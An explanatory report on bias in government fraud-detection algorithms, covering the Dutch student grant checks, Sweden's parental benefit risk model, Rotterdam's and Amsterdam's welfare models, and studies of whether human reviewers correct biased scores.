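Students won about one in four court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) criticises the lack of any judicial investigation into discrimination. As in the childcare cases, a judge decided one student's case at a time, while the lawyers could compare their clients.

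### A bias test that needs no data on background

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether DUO could have found the problem without Statistics Netherlands. They used a clustering tool, which sorts people into groups that aren't defined in advance.

The tool starts with all students in one group and splits it by education, age and distance. It then repeatedly splits the group whose members differ most in how often the profile rated them high risk, until further splits would make the groups too small. The researchers ran it on 80% of the 2014 data and used the other 20% to test whether the differences it found were real or due to chance.

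| Group | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly far from their parents, all at university | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly in vocational education, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The researchers added the last column afterwards, using totals from Statistics Netherlands. Without that column, DUO would have seen that the profile singled out vocational students living near their parents, but someone would still have had to ask who those students were.

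This is a modest test of the tool because the profile calculated its scores mainly from the same three characteristics. The tool therefore largely recovered a formula that DUO could have read directly. The exact groups it finds also depend on its settings. In an earlier run by Algorithm Audit, the high-risk group was smaller and consisted entirely of students in the higher levels of vocational education. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts. They applied it to the scores rather than the staff's picks, where most of the gap arose.

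### The apology, the repayments and random checks

On 1 March 2024 Education Minister Robbert Dijkgraaf concluded from PwC's work that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, meaning that apparently neutral criteria had disadvantaged one group. He apologised on behalf of the cabinet, and DUO's director-general also apologised. The Dutch Ministry of Education (2024) acknowledged that it and DUO had not taken enough care in designing and maintaining the checks, but said the investigations had not shown direct discrimination.

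When the Statistics Netherlands figures came out that May, ministry officials noted that the bias looked stronger than PwC's work had suggested and seemed to extend to the home visits. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority later found using the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful because the criteria had no objective justification.

The government announced a €61 million compensation plan in 2024, according to Holstege and colleagues. An even split among the almost 10,000 students DUO accused would give each about €6,100, or roughly two and a half years of the extra grant.

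DUO switched to random checks after dropping the profile. A state commission has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling altogether and check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Either option would take many more checks to find the same number of misusers. In 2014 DUO found misuse among 38.9% of the students it selected and 3.6% of those in the random sample. At those rates, finding 100 misusers takes about 260 selected cases or 2,800 random ones. But a random sample of that size would have let DUO measure how often each group misused the grant.

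## Sweden's parental benefit checks: scored cases compared with random ones

DUO's random sample was too small to show whether one group of students misused the grant more often than another. Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, had a larger sample for a benefit it pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. In 2017 it checked about 1,000 claimants picked at random and several thousand picked by a computer model. An official inspectorate then obtained both sets of results, broken down by sex, background, income and education.

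### How a claim reached an investigator

Arnek and Lovén, two of the agency's analysts, report in *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018) that about 837,000 people received the benefit in 2017, at an average of 923 kronor a day. A computer made 61% of that year's four million decisions without an employee looking at the claim. It compared each claim with the agency's own records, which don't show whether the parent missed work or the child missed nursery. To find out, someone has to ask the employer and the nursery.

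Until the end of 2012, parents had to send in a certificate of the child's absence. The government dropped this rule because of the paperwork. To make up for it, officials planned to check about 5% of applications at random and to score claims with a risk profile. The agency did 93,150 random checks in 2013 but only 1,065 in 2017. By then, nearly 95% of its checks were targeted.

About 15 employees in the northern town of Skellefteå did both kinds of check, and from November 2016 they did them before the agency paid. Until then, a caseworker who found an error also judged whether the parent might have made it on purpose and should go to the fraud investigators. The agency replaced that judgement with a fixed rule that sent a case with an error to the investigators if the application was high-risk and the parent had already claimed a certain amount. Other parents with an error had their later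 applications checked for a while. The agency wanted to send the investigators no more cases than they could handle.

### The defence that a person always decides

Anders Viseth, who oversees the agency's fraud algorithm, argued in 2024 that an investigation disadvantages nobody because a person makes the final decision in every case. The agency also told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that people entitled to a benefit receive it whether or not the system flags them.

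The score did not refuse anyone money by itself, so the defence is accurate about the final decision. But an investigation can harm even a parent who wins. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom that examined the system with the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet, found that investigations delayed payments and left some parents without money for basic essentials. Most other parents were paid quickly and without human involvement. The late 2016 rule also weakens the defence, because it removed the caseworker who could have judged an error to be an honest mistake before the case reached a fraud investigator.

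Sweden's social insurance inspectorate, ISF, reviewed fraud investigations from 2024 across Försäkringskassan's benefits and found weak documentation and poorly explained decisions. It also questioned whether some of the investigators' steps were lawful and whether the investigations were objective and impartial. Försäkringskassan replied in *Svar på ISF-rapport Kontrollutredningar vid misstänkta bidragsbrott* (2026) that its own quality review had found similar problems with documentation and reasoning, and that it had since trained staff and tightened the rules on unannounced home visits.

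### How the journalists got the data

Försäkringskassan refused Lighthouse's requests for three years. The journalists then found a 2018 ISF report, which concluded that the profile "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". They asked ISF for the data behind the report, and ISF gave them the dataset that Försäkringskassan had refused to release.

The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency checked in 2017, 1,047 chosen at random and 5,082 by the model. It records whether each check found a mistake. The data came in five versions, each split by one characteristic. One of these characteristics was foreign background, which meant that the person or both parents were born abroad. Because the versions can't be joined, nobody could test whether, for example, women born abroad fared worse than other women.

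### What the random checks add

The files on selected people are enough to count how many women the model flagged wrongly. To say how likely that was to happen to a woman who had made no mistake, one also has to know how many such women there were:

wrong-flag rate = people in the group flagged without a mistake ÷ (size of the group × share of the group without a mistake)

Only the numerator comes from the selected cases. The denominator includes people the model may not have selected, and Lighthouse Reports estimated both figures in it from the random checks. For example, men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so the journalists assumed they made up the same share of the 977,730 applicants. They then used the share of men in the random sample who had made no mistake to estimate how many of all male applicants had made none.

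The table gives Lighthouse's results as ratios, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Group, and whom it is compared with | Chance of selection | Chance of being wrongly flagged | Hit rate | Mistake rate that would justify the selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 3.0 |
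| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 | 3.9 |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies the selection ratio by the hit-rate ratio, which gives how many times as often the model caught someone from that group with a mistake. The group would have had to make mistakes that many times as often for people with mistakes to have had the same chance of being caught regardless of group.

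In the random checks, women made no more mistakes than men. Lighthouse found that each of the other three groups made up a larger share of the mistakes the model caught than of the mistakes in the random sample. Their real ratios were therefore lower than those in the last column, although people in these groups may still have made more mistakes than others.

The random sample's small size matters most for the finding about women. With about 590 women and 460 men, chance alone could shift the gap between their mistake rates by about 6 percentage points either way. Arnek and Lovén report mistakes in about a third of that year's random checks, so if women made mistakes 1.4 times as often as men, the rates would be roughly 38% for women and 28% for men. A gap that large would probably have shown up in the sample.

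If the profile's overall hit rate of 64% applied to these cases, the model flagged only about three in every 1,000 parents who had made no mistake.

### What the selected cases show on their own

Someone who saw only the 5,082 scored cases would reach almost the opposite conclusion about some groups. In those cases, the model was right more often about people with a foreign background than about those with a Swedish one. A manager comparing hit rates would conclude that the model flagged people with a foreign background only on stronger evidence, and might even suggest checking more of them.

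At the ratios above, women made up about two-thirds of the people selected and made nearly as large a share of the mistakes found. The files would therefore contain almost twice as many mistakes by women as by men, which would make women look like the bigger problem. Nothing in the files would show that the model had selected women more often than their mistakes warranted.

The profile would also look very accurate to the manager, but its error rate isn't directly comparable with that of the random checks, because staff checked more applications per person. They found errors for 64% of the people the profile picked in 2017, compared with about 34% of the random checks, and the agency defended its models as more accurate than random selection. Staff checked 18,525 targeted applications from 7,548 people, about two and a half each, but little more than one from each randomly chosen person.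 If every application had a one-in-three chance of an error, independently of the others, checking two and a half per person would find at least one error for about 63% of people, however the agency had chosen them.

The same people tend to repeat errors, and staff checked some later applications because they had found an error in an earlier one. The profile therefore probably did better than random selection, but by less than the difference between 64% and 34%.

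### What the comparison leaves open

The data come from 2017, and the agency refused to release newer figures. It also refused to disclose the code and the inputs, so Lighthouse couldn't say why the model picked some groups more than others. Heavy use of the benefit is one possible reason, since the agency used past claims to decide which errors went to fraud investigators. If the model also counted past claims, it would tend to pick the parent who stays home more.

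The data also count large and small mistakes equally. When the agency rechecked 1,013 of the random cases from 2017, it found that 269 would have led to a wrong payment, and in 40 of those only part of a day was wrong. A defender of the profile could argue that it targeted large errors, which might be more common in some groups. This dataset can't be used to test that because it doesn't include amounts.

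The random checks show how common errors are but not whether parents made them on purpose, as Arnek and Lovén wrote in 2018. But the agency later estimated from a random sample that parents defrauded it of 800 million kronor a year through this benefit. According to Lighthouse, it had counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with errors counted as fraud, compared with just over 6% under a four-day threshold. The agency declined to explain why it chose two days, saying that an explanation would help people commit fraud.

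### Which standard of fairness applies

ISF had compared each group's share of the mistakes the model caught with its share of the mistakes in the random sample. The agency rejected the finding and said it was unclear whether such tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". It had a point, because the usual standards conflict when groups make mistakes at different rates. But women and men made mistakes about equally often, so an accurate enough model could have met all the standards at once. This model failed each standard for women, who were more likely to be selected, more likely to be wrongly flagged and slightly less likely to have made a mistake when flagged.

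The agency later wrote its own test, which Lighthouse obtained through a freedom-of-information request. It has two steps:

1. The agency compares a group's share of the selected people with its share of the random sample. The group fails if its share has doubled, halved, or moved by more than 30 percentage points.
2. Only for a group that fails, the agency compares its share of the selected people with its share of the mistakes found among them. A difference of more than 10 points is a second failure, and the legal department then decides whether to use the model anyway.

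Women were 56% of the random sample, and the model would fail the first step only if men's share fell by half, from 44% of that sample to 22% of the people selected. Women could therefore be 78% of the people selected, which would make a woman about 2.8 times as likely as a man to be picked.

The second step uses only selected cases, so it has the same blind spot as the manager in the example. It is also lenient, since a group that made up half of the selected people could pass with a hit rate a third lower than everyone else's.

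Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through both steps. Only people with higher education failed the first step, because the model picked so few of them. Every group passed the second, so the agency would have had no reason to change the model.

In 2024 the agency did not dispute Lighthouse's findings or the design of the analysis. It argued instead that being investigated is not a disadvantage. When asked why, in that case, it had an equal-treatment test, it said only that it had found one "appropriate".

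### Secrecy and earlier warnings

The agency said that details of its models would help fraudsters avoid detection. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the inputs and their weights, since a parent who knew them might adjust a claim. It doesn't justify hiding the results by group, because people can't change where they were born to escape a check. The agency also refused to tell Lighthouse how many people its algorithms had flagged, although Arnek and Lovén had already published the figure for this benefit, which was 7,401 people in 2017.

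Officials had raised concerns before the journalists did. In 2016 the government's Integrity Committee described the practice as "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to people's privacy. The ISF report followed in 2018, and in 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. None of these warnings stopped the agency from using the profile. Lighthouse found that claimants did not know an algorithm had picked them, so they could hardly complain about it.

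### Withdrawal without a ruling

Amnesty International called for an end to the system when the investigation came out in November 2024. In a May 2025 report to the government, Försäkringskassan (2025) still listed risk profiles among the AI tools it was using and called them effective against benefit fraud. It also warned that AI systems can discriminate and that people tend to follow their results uncritically.

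The following month the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened a case. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse article and asked which personal data the agency used and whether it had assessed the privacy risks. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the machine-learning profile for this benefit a little over a month earlier. In *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY closed the case that November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. The Dutch authority, by contrast, fined the finance ministry two years after the childcare model's last run. No Swedish regulator has ruled on whether the profile was lawful.

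A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency had stopped using the profile in order to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI regulation. The agency had no plans to bring it back, because employers now send it data on absences. If those data are good, they should help more than a better model would, since they show directly whether the parent was at work, though not whether the child was at nursery.

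In spring 2026 the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, published a review of how seven Swedish agencies, including Försäkringskassan, guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) found that the agencies respond well to complaints but seldom look for risks themselves, partly because they are unsure which methods data protection rules allow. It did not investigate whether discrimination had occurred. Riksrevisionen told all seven agencies to examine the risk regularly. The government agreed that these gaps could leave discrimination undetected and asked the Equality Ombudsman to support the agencies. ISF had found one workable method in 2018, and the records it later gave to Lighthouse did not name anyone.

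## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model before launch

In Sweden, outsiders had to compare the results of the checks by group after the agency had already made its selections. Amsterdam made that comparison itself before its welfare model affected any applicants. It found a bias, tried to correct it, tested the model on live applications and then abandoned the model. Nearby Rotterdam had already shown how such a project could go wrong when it launched a welfare model without comparing groups first.

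### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model to score how likely each of them was to be breaking the rules, and in an average year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which learned from 12,707 past investigations. Its 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood and command of Dutch. Some were caseworkers' opinions, for example about a person's appearance or how outgoing they were.

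According to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), Annemarie de Rotte, director of the city's income department, said consultants always assessed the people with high scores and decided whether to remove their benefits. The consultants could clear someone, but they couldn't undo the selection. One 61-year-old woman whom the model picked had done nothing wrong, and the city took more than five months to close her case. The consultants also weren't a fully independent check, because the score was partly based on their colleagues' opinions.

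Rotterdam tested its model in 2017, mainly to see how often investigating the people it selected led the city to end a benefit or reclaim money. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's report, compares 151 high scorers with a random control group. About 40% of the investigations of high scorers had one of these results, compared with 30% in the control group. The team expected to save about €2 million a year and concluded that the model was ready for large-scale use.

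The code for Rotterdam's model included a script that checked whether any sex, age group, district or relationship status was over-represented among the high scores. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script, but that its own similar tests later found bias. It changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had also warned that year that the model was likely to produce biased results. By 2023 the city was choosing people to investigate at random.

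The journalists obtained the model and rebuilt the scoring. They found the training data in the source code of some charts, where the city had accidentally left it. To isolate the effect of sex, they scored two copies of the data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get one as people who spoke it well, and migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men. Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

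Rotterdam withheld the results of its past investigations, so the journalists couldn't test whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often. The city could have tested this itself, because it also investigated recipients picked at random and found violations in about 21% of those cases.

### Amsterdam's 15 inputs

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, call applicants in or visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people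 and find errors in a larger share of cases. Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much have to pay it back.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. But they trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn the habits of the staff who had chosen and judged those cases.

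The city planned three rounds of case review, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. One employee would check whether a flagged application merited an investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to prevent automation bias. Staff in the income department could refer an application that the model had not flagged. But as at other agencies, each employee would judge one application at a time, so any comparison between groups had to come from separate tests of the model.

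### The welfare recipients' council

The project team first presented Smart Check in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare policy. The members objected to inputs such as year of birth, and the team removed age and some others. In March 2022 the council nevertheless advised the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate". It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

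The city went ahead with the project after its data protection officer, its privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it. The advisory council could get inputs removed but could not stop the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the live trial, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. But two months after the council gave its advice, the first test results justified one of its concerns.

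### How the city measured fairness

The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group. In the notation used earlier, where s is the share of a group that the agency selects and h is the hit rate,

share of the group wrongly flagged = s × (1 − h)

A city can calculate this measure from the results of flagged cases and the number of applicants in each group, without knowing how many errors the model missed. The city therefore doesn't need random checks, but it does need data on which group each applicant belongs to. Amsterdam had this data for sex, age and nationality.

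Lighthouse Reports published figures for the first version of the model that show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
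| Share flagged among those whom staff saw no need to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the four measures and Dutch applicants worse by the second. The city rejected that measure because it concerns the efficiency of the model's predictions more than the burden on vulnerable groups.

The city's own measure is also incomplete. The figures imply that staff saw no need to investigate 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share in the third row to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The number of wrong flags per 100 applicants would have been the same in both groups, but a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

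### A first test without consequences for applicants

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged. The results had no effect on the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The model had no input for sex or nationality, so these differences must have come from its other inputs.

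The city also measured its caseworkers' selection in the same way, which few agencies do before replacing people with a model. At the Dutch student finance agency, nobody measured how much selection by hand widened the gap until after the checks had ended. Amsterdam's caseworkers had the opposite bias from the model. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

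This doesn't prove that the caseworkers were harder on Dutch applicants. A flag counted as wrong only if the investigation found nothing. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants' papers, fewer of them would count as wrongly flagged, and the caseworkers would appear biased against the Dutch. Staff also judged the model's flags, so the contrast between the model and the caseworkers is probably more reliable than either result alone.

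### Reweighting the training data

The project team knew that the city would cancel the model if they couldn't correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others.

In an invented training set, staff judged 30 of 50 non-Western applicants worth investigating, and 20 of 50 Western ones. A common form of reweighting would assign these weights:

| Training example | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
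|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Western, worth investigating | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |

After reweighting, both groups appear to have errors equally often, so the model is less likely to treat inputs that are more common among non-Western applicants as signs of an error. Reweighting corrects the original difference if it came from biased investigations, but removes a real pattern from the data if non-Western applicants did make more errors. Records of past investigations aren't enough to tell which is true.

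Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction, and after they were applied, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between the two groups. The team had corrected only for nationality, so the disparity between men and women remained. The gap between full-time parents and people without children, already present in the first version, grew. The city missed this because its bias analysis didn't cover parenthood.

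### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias had reversed, and women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, while Dutch applicants were more likely to be than non-Dutch ones. Parents were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

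Investigations probably rose because of the model's training data. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model may have overestimated how often applications contained errors. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application.

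The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but it doesn't directly explain the reversal between men and women, because the team hadn't adjusted for sex. Chance may have played a part. If the 1,600 applications were split evenly between men and women, a 22% difference would be within the normal range of chance unless the model wrongly flagged about a fifth or more of all applicants. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from earlier ones in ways that affected the scores.

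Published accounts of the pilot disagree. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives a less favourable account, which is better supported because it is based on detailed results that the city supplied.

The pilot didn't test the model and caseworkers side by side. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. The reviewers were probably the enforcement employees who checked flagged applications, and their reviews couldn't show whom caseworkers would have flagged on their own. The comparison therefore used caseworkers' earlier results, from a different set of applicants. Having caseworkers screen the same 1,600 applications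 without seeing the model's labels would have allowed a direct comparison.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the project. The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But the city required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and de Koning said the team could not "definitely" say that it met this condition.

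Under this condition, even an inconclusive test was a reason to stop. In Sweden, by contrast, the agency could keep using its profile unless a group failed both steps of a lenient test. The IRS agreed to monitor its results without saying which result would make it change course. Groot Wassink also had the authority to act on what the test found. The legal adviser at the Dutch benefits office and the national ombudsman had each criticised part of the office's system, but neither could stop it.

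Outside scrutiny probably made continuing harder. Groot Wassink later said that other parties would have been right to criticise him for a pilot with enormous bias. The city had also given journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists wrote tests that city staff ran, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as probably the first of its kind. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the findings were substantially the same.

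The project cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Groot Wassink's decision became final the following April, when council members agreed to it.

### Whether the city should have tried

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on the project, thought from early 2023 that the model had problems that nobody could fix. One was that equal treatment of migrants and non-migrants doesn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. A city can always divide people into smaller groups, but bias gets harder to detect as the groups shrink. The gap for parents, which the city hadn't looked for, supports this argument. De Zwart also doubted that a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, which no bias test can settle. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, partly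 because it had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk.

In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), written for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology similarly argues that measurements and technical corrections are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination. The risk also depends on how selection affects people and whether they can get mistakes corrected in time. But in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university magazine *Cursor*, she calls it a difficult question whether governments should stop using such algorithms altogether. She adds that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception, since it found a large disparity without affecting anyone, though the pattern in the pilot appeared only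 when the model scored real applicants.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that stopping the model meant going back to caseworkers who were biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing process discriminates and adds that the council had always said so.

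Berkers and Chen are right that ending the project didn't protect applicants from bias. But in the pilot, the model neither treated people more fairly nor found more errors than the caseworkers, which weakens this as an argument for using it. The city could still have required its caseworkers, like the model, to show that they weren't discriminating. By June 2025, it had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and postponed it several times.

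## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a biased score

Amsterdam ended its project before anyone could learn whether training and written instructions would keep staff from automatically accepting the model's flags. Researchers elsewhere have studied people who see a score or recommendation and can overrule it. Their studies concern teachers, job and loan applicants, and children reported as possible victims of abuse, so they apply to tax audits only by analogy.

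Reviewers can fail to correct a biased score because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias, in which people either follow wrong advice despite evidence against it or do nothing because the system gave no alert. Reviewers can also fail through selective adherence, following advice when it fits a stereotype and doubting it when it doesn't.

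Unlike plain automation bias, selective adherence can create a gap between groups that the system did not have. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups. Reviewers with plain automation bias might catch 10 of the mistakes in each group, leaving 90 wrong flags in each. Reviewers who adhere selectively might catch 10 in one group and 40 in the other, leaving 90 and 60.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

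Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both failures in survey experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias.

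A repeat of the test with 904 participants varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

A third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefit affair had become a national scandal. They showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have avoided answers they knew would look bad. If the scandal explains the result, officials could become less alert as they forget it.

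The comparison with a human expert also limits what the experiments can show about automation bias. They test whether people trust a computer more than an expert, so someone who accepts any official-looking advice would show no automation bias and still be a poor check on a score.

### Advice that professionals knew could discriminate

In an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

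The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done the tasks used to judge them. To imitate a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To imitate a loan, they received money, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done more sums or repaid more.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" model, which used age, education, income and an interview score. The other 477 got advice from a "generic" model, which also used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Those who got advice also saw how each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

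People were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. They didn't follow either model very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but the advice still changed whom they favoured.

| Advice | Choice between men and women | Choice between Germans and Italians |
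|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

A reviewer can therefore disagree with a model often and still pass on its bias. When two applicants look about equally good, a score that slightly favors one of them is enough to change the average result over thousands of choices. An agency that counts how often its staff overrule a score would miss this bias.

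The professionals had little reason to resist the models' influence. Most of them would have earned more by following either model than they did by making their own choices, and the researchers paid them nothing for being fair. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they said they saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. An examiner in an office that values a low no-change rate is in a similar position, since they get no credit for dropping a doubtful selection to improve balance between groups.

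Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic model more when it agreed with their own preferences, which sounds like selective adherence. Their data support this conclusion only weakly, because people's stated preferences influenced their choices just as strongly when they had no model. The same pattern would appear if people added their own preferences to whatever advice they got.

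### Allegheny County's child welfare workers

The best-known evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores how likely a child is to end up in foster care. For many reports, staff can make the decision regardless of the score.

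*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares child welfare workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
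| The score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers who could see the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers investigated fewer children than they would have by following the score alone, and the difference was largest for Black children. In that sense they corrected the score and kept the tool from widening the disparity. But the gap was almost the same as before the tool was introduced, so there is little sign in these figures that they reduced the existing disparity.

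The figures also do not establish how much of either gap was bias, since that depends on how many children in each group were in danger. The researchers also compared the accuracy of the score alone with that of the workers' decisions, using the outcomes that the tool predicts. Accuracy differed between the two groups by 13.6 points for the score alone and 5.8 points for the workers. The researchers advise caution about this measure because an investigation can affect whether a child goes into foster care. Workers also told the researchers that they were not trying to predict the same thing as the tool.

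Allegheny's staff were used to overruling the score. A glitch in the first version of the tool had produced wrong scores, and Green, who is sceptical of human oversight in general, cites an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of them. The county also trains staff and asks them for a written reason and a supervisor's approval when they override a score, so overruling the tool takes more work than accepting it.

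### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny comparison uses a simulated rule, so it can't show how the score affected the workers' own judgement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county that can, because the researchers randomly chose the families for which staff could see a score. The trial followed 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. The tool, which is related to Allegheny's, rated each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years.

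On weekday mornings, teams of about five people went through the new reports. Someone read the whole allegation aloud, and then a team member, usually the supervisor, checked for the family's score, which was not always available. The team discussed each report until it reached a unanimous decision. Checking was voluntary, but according to the notes, teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

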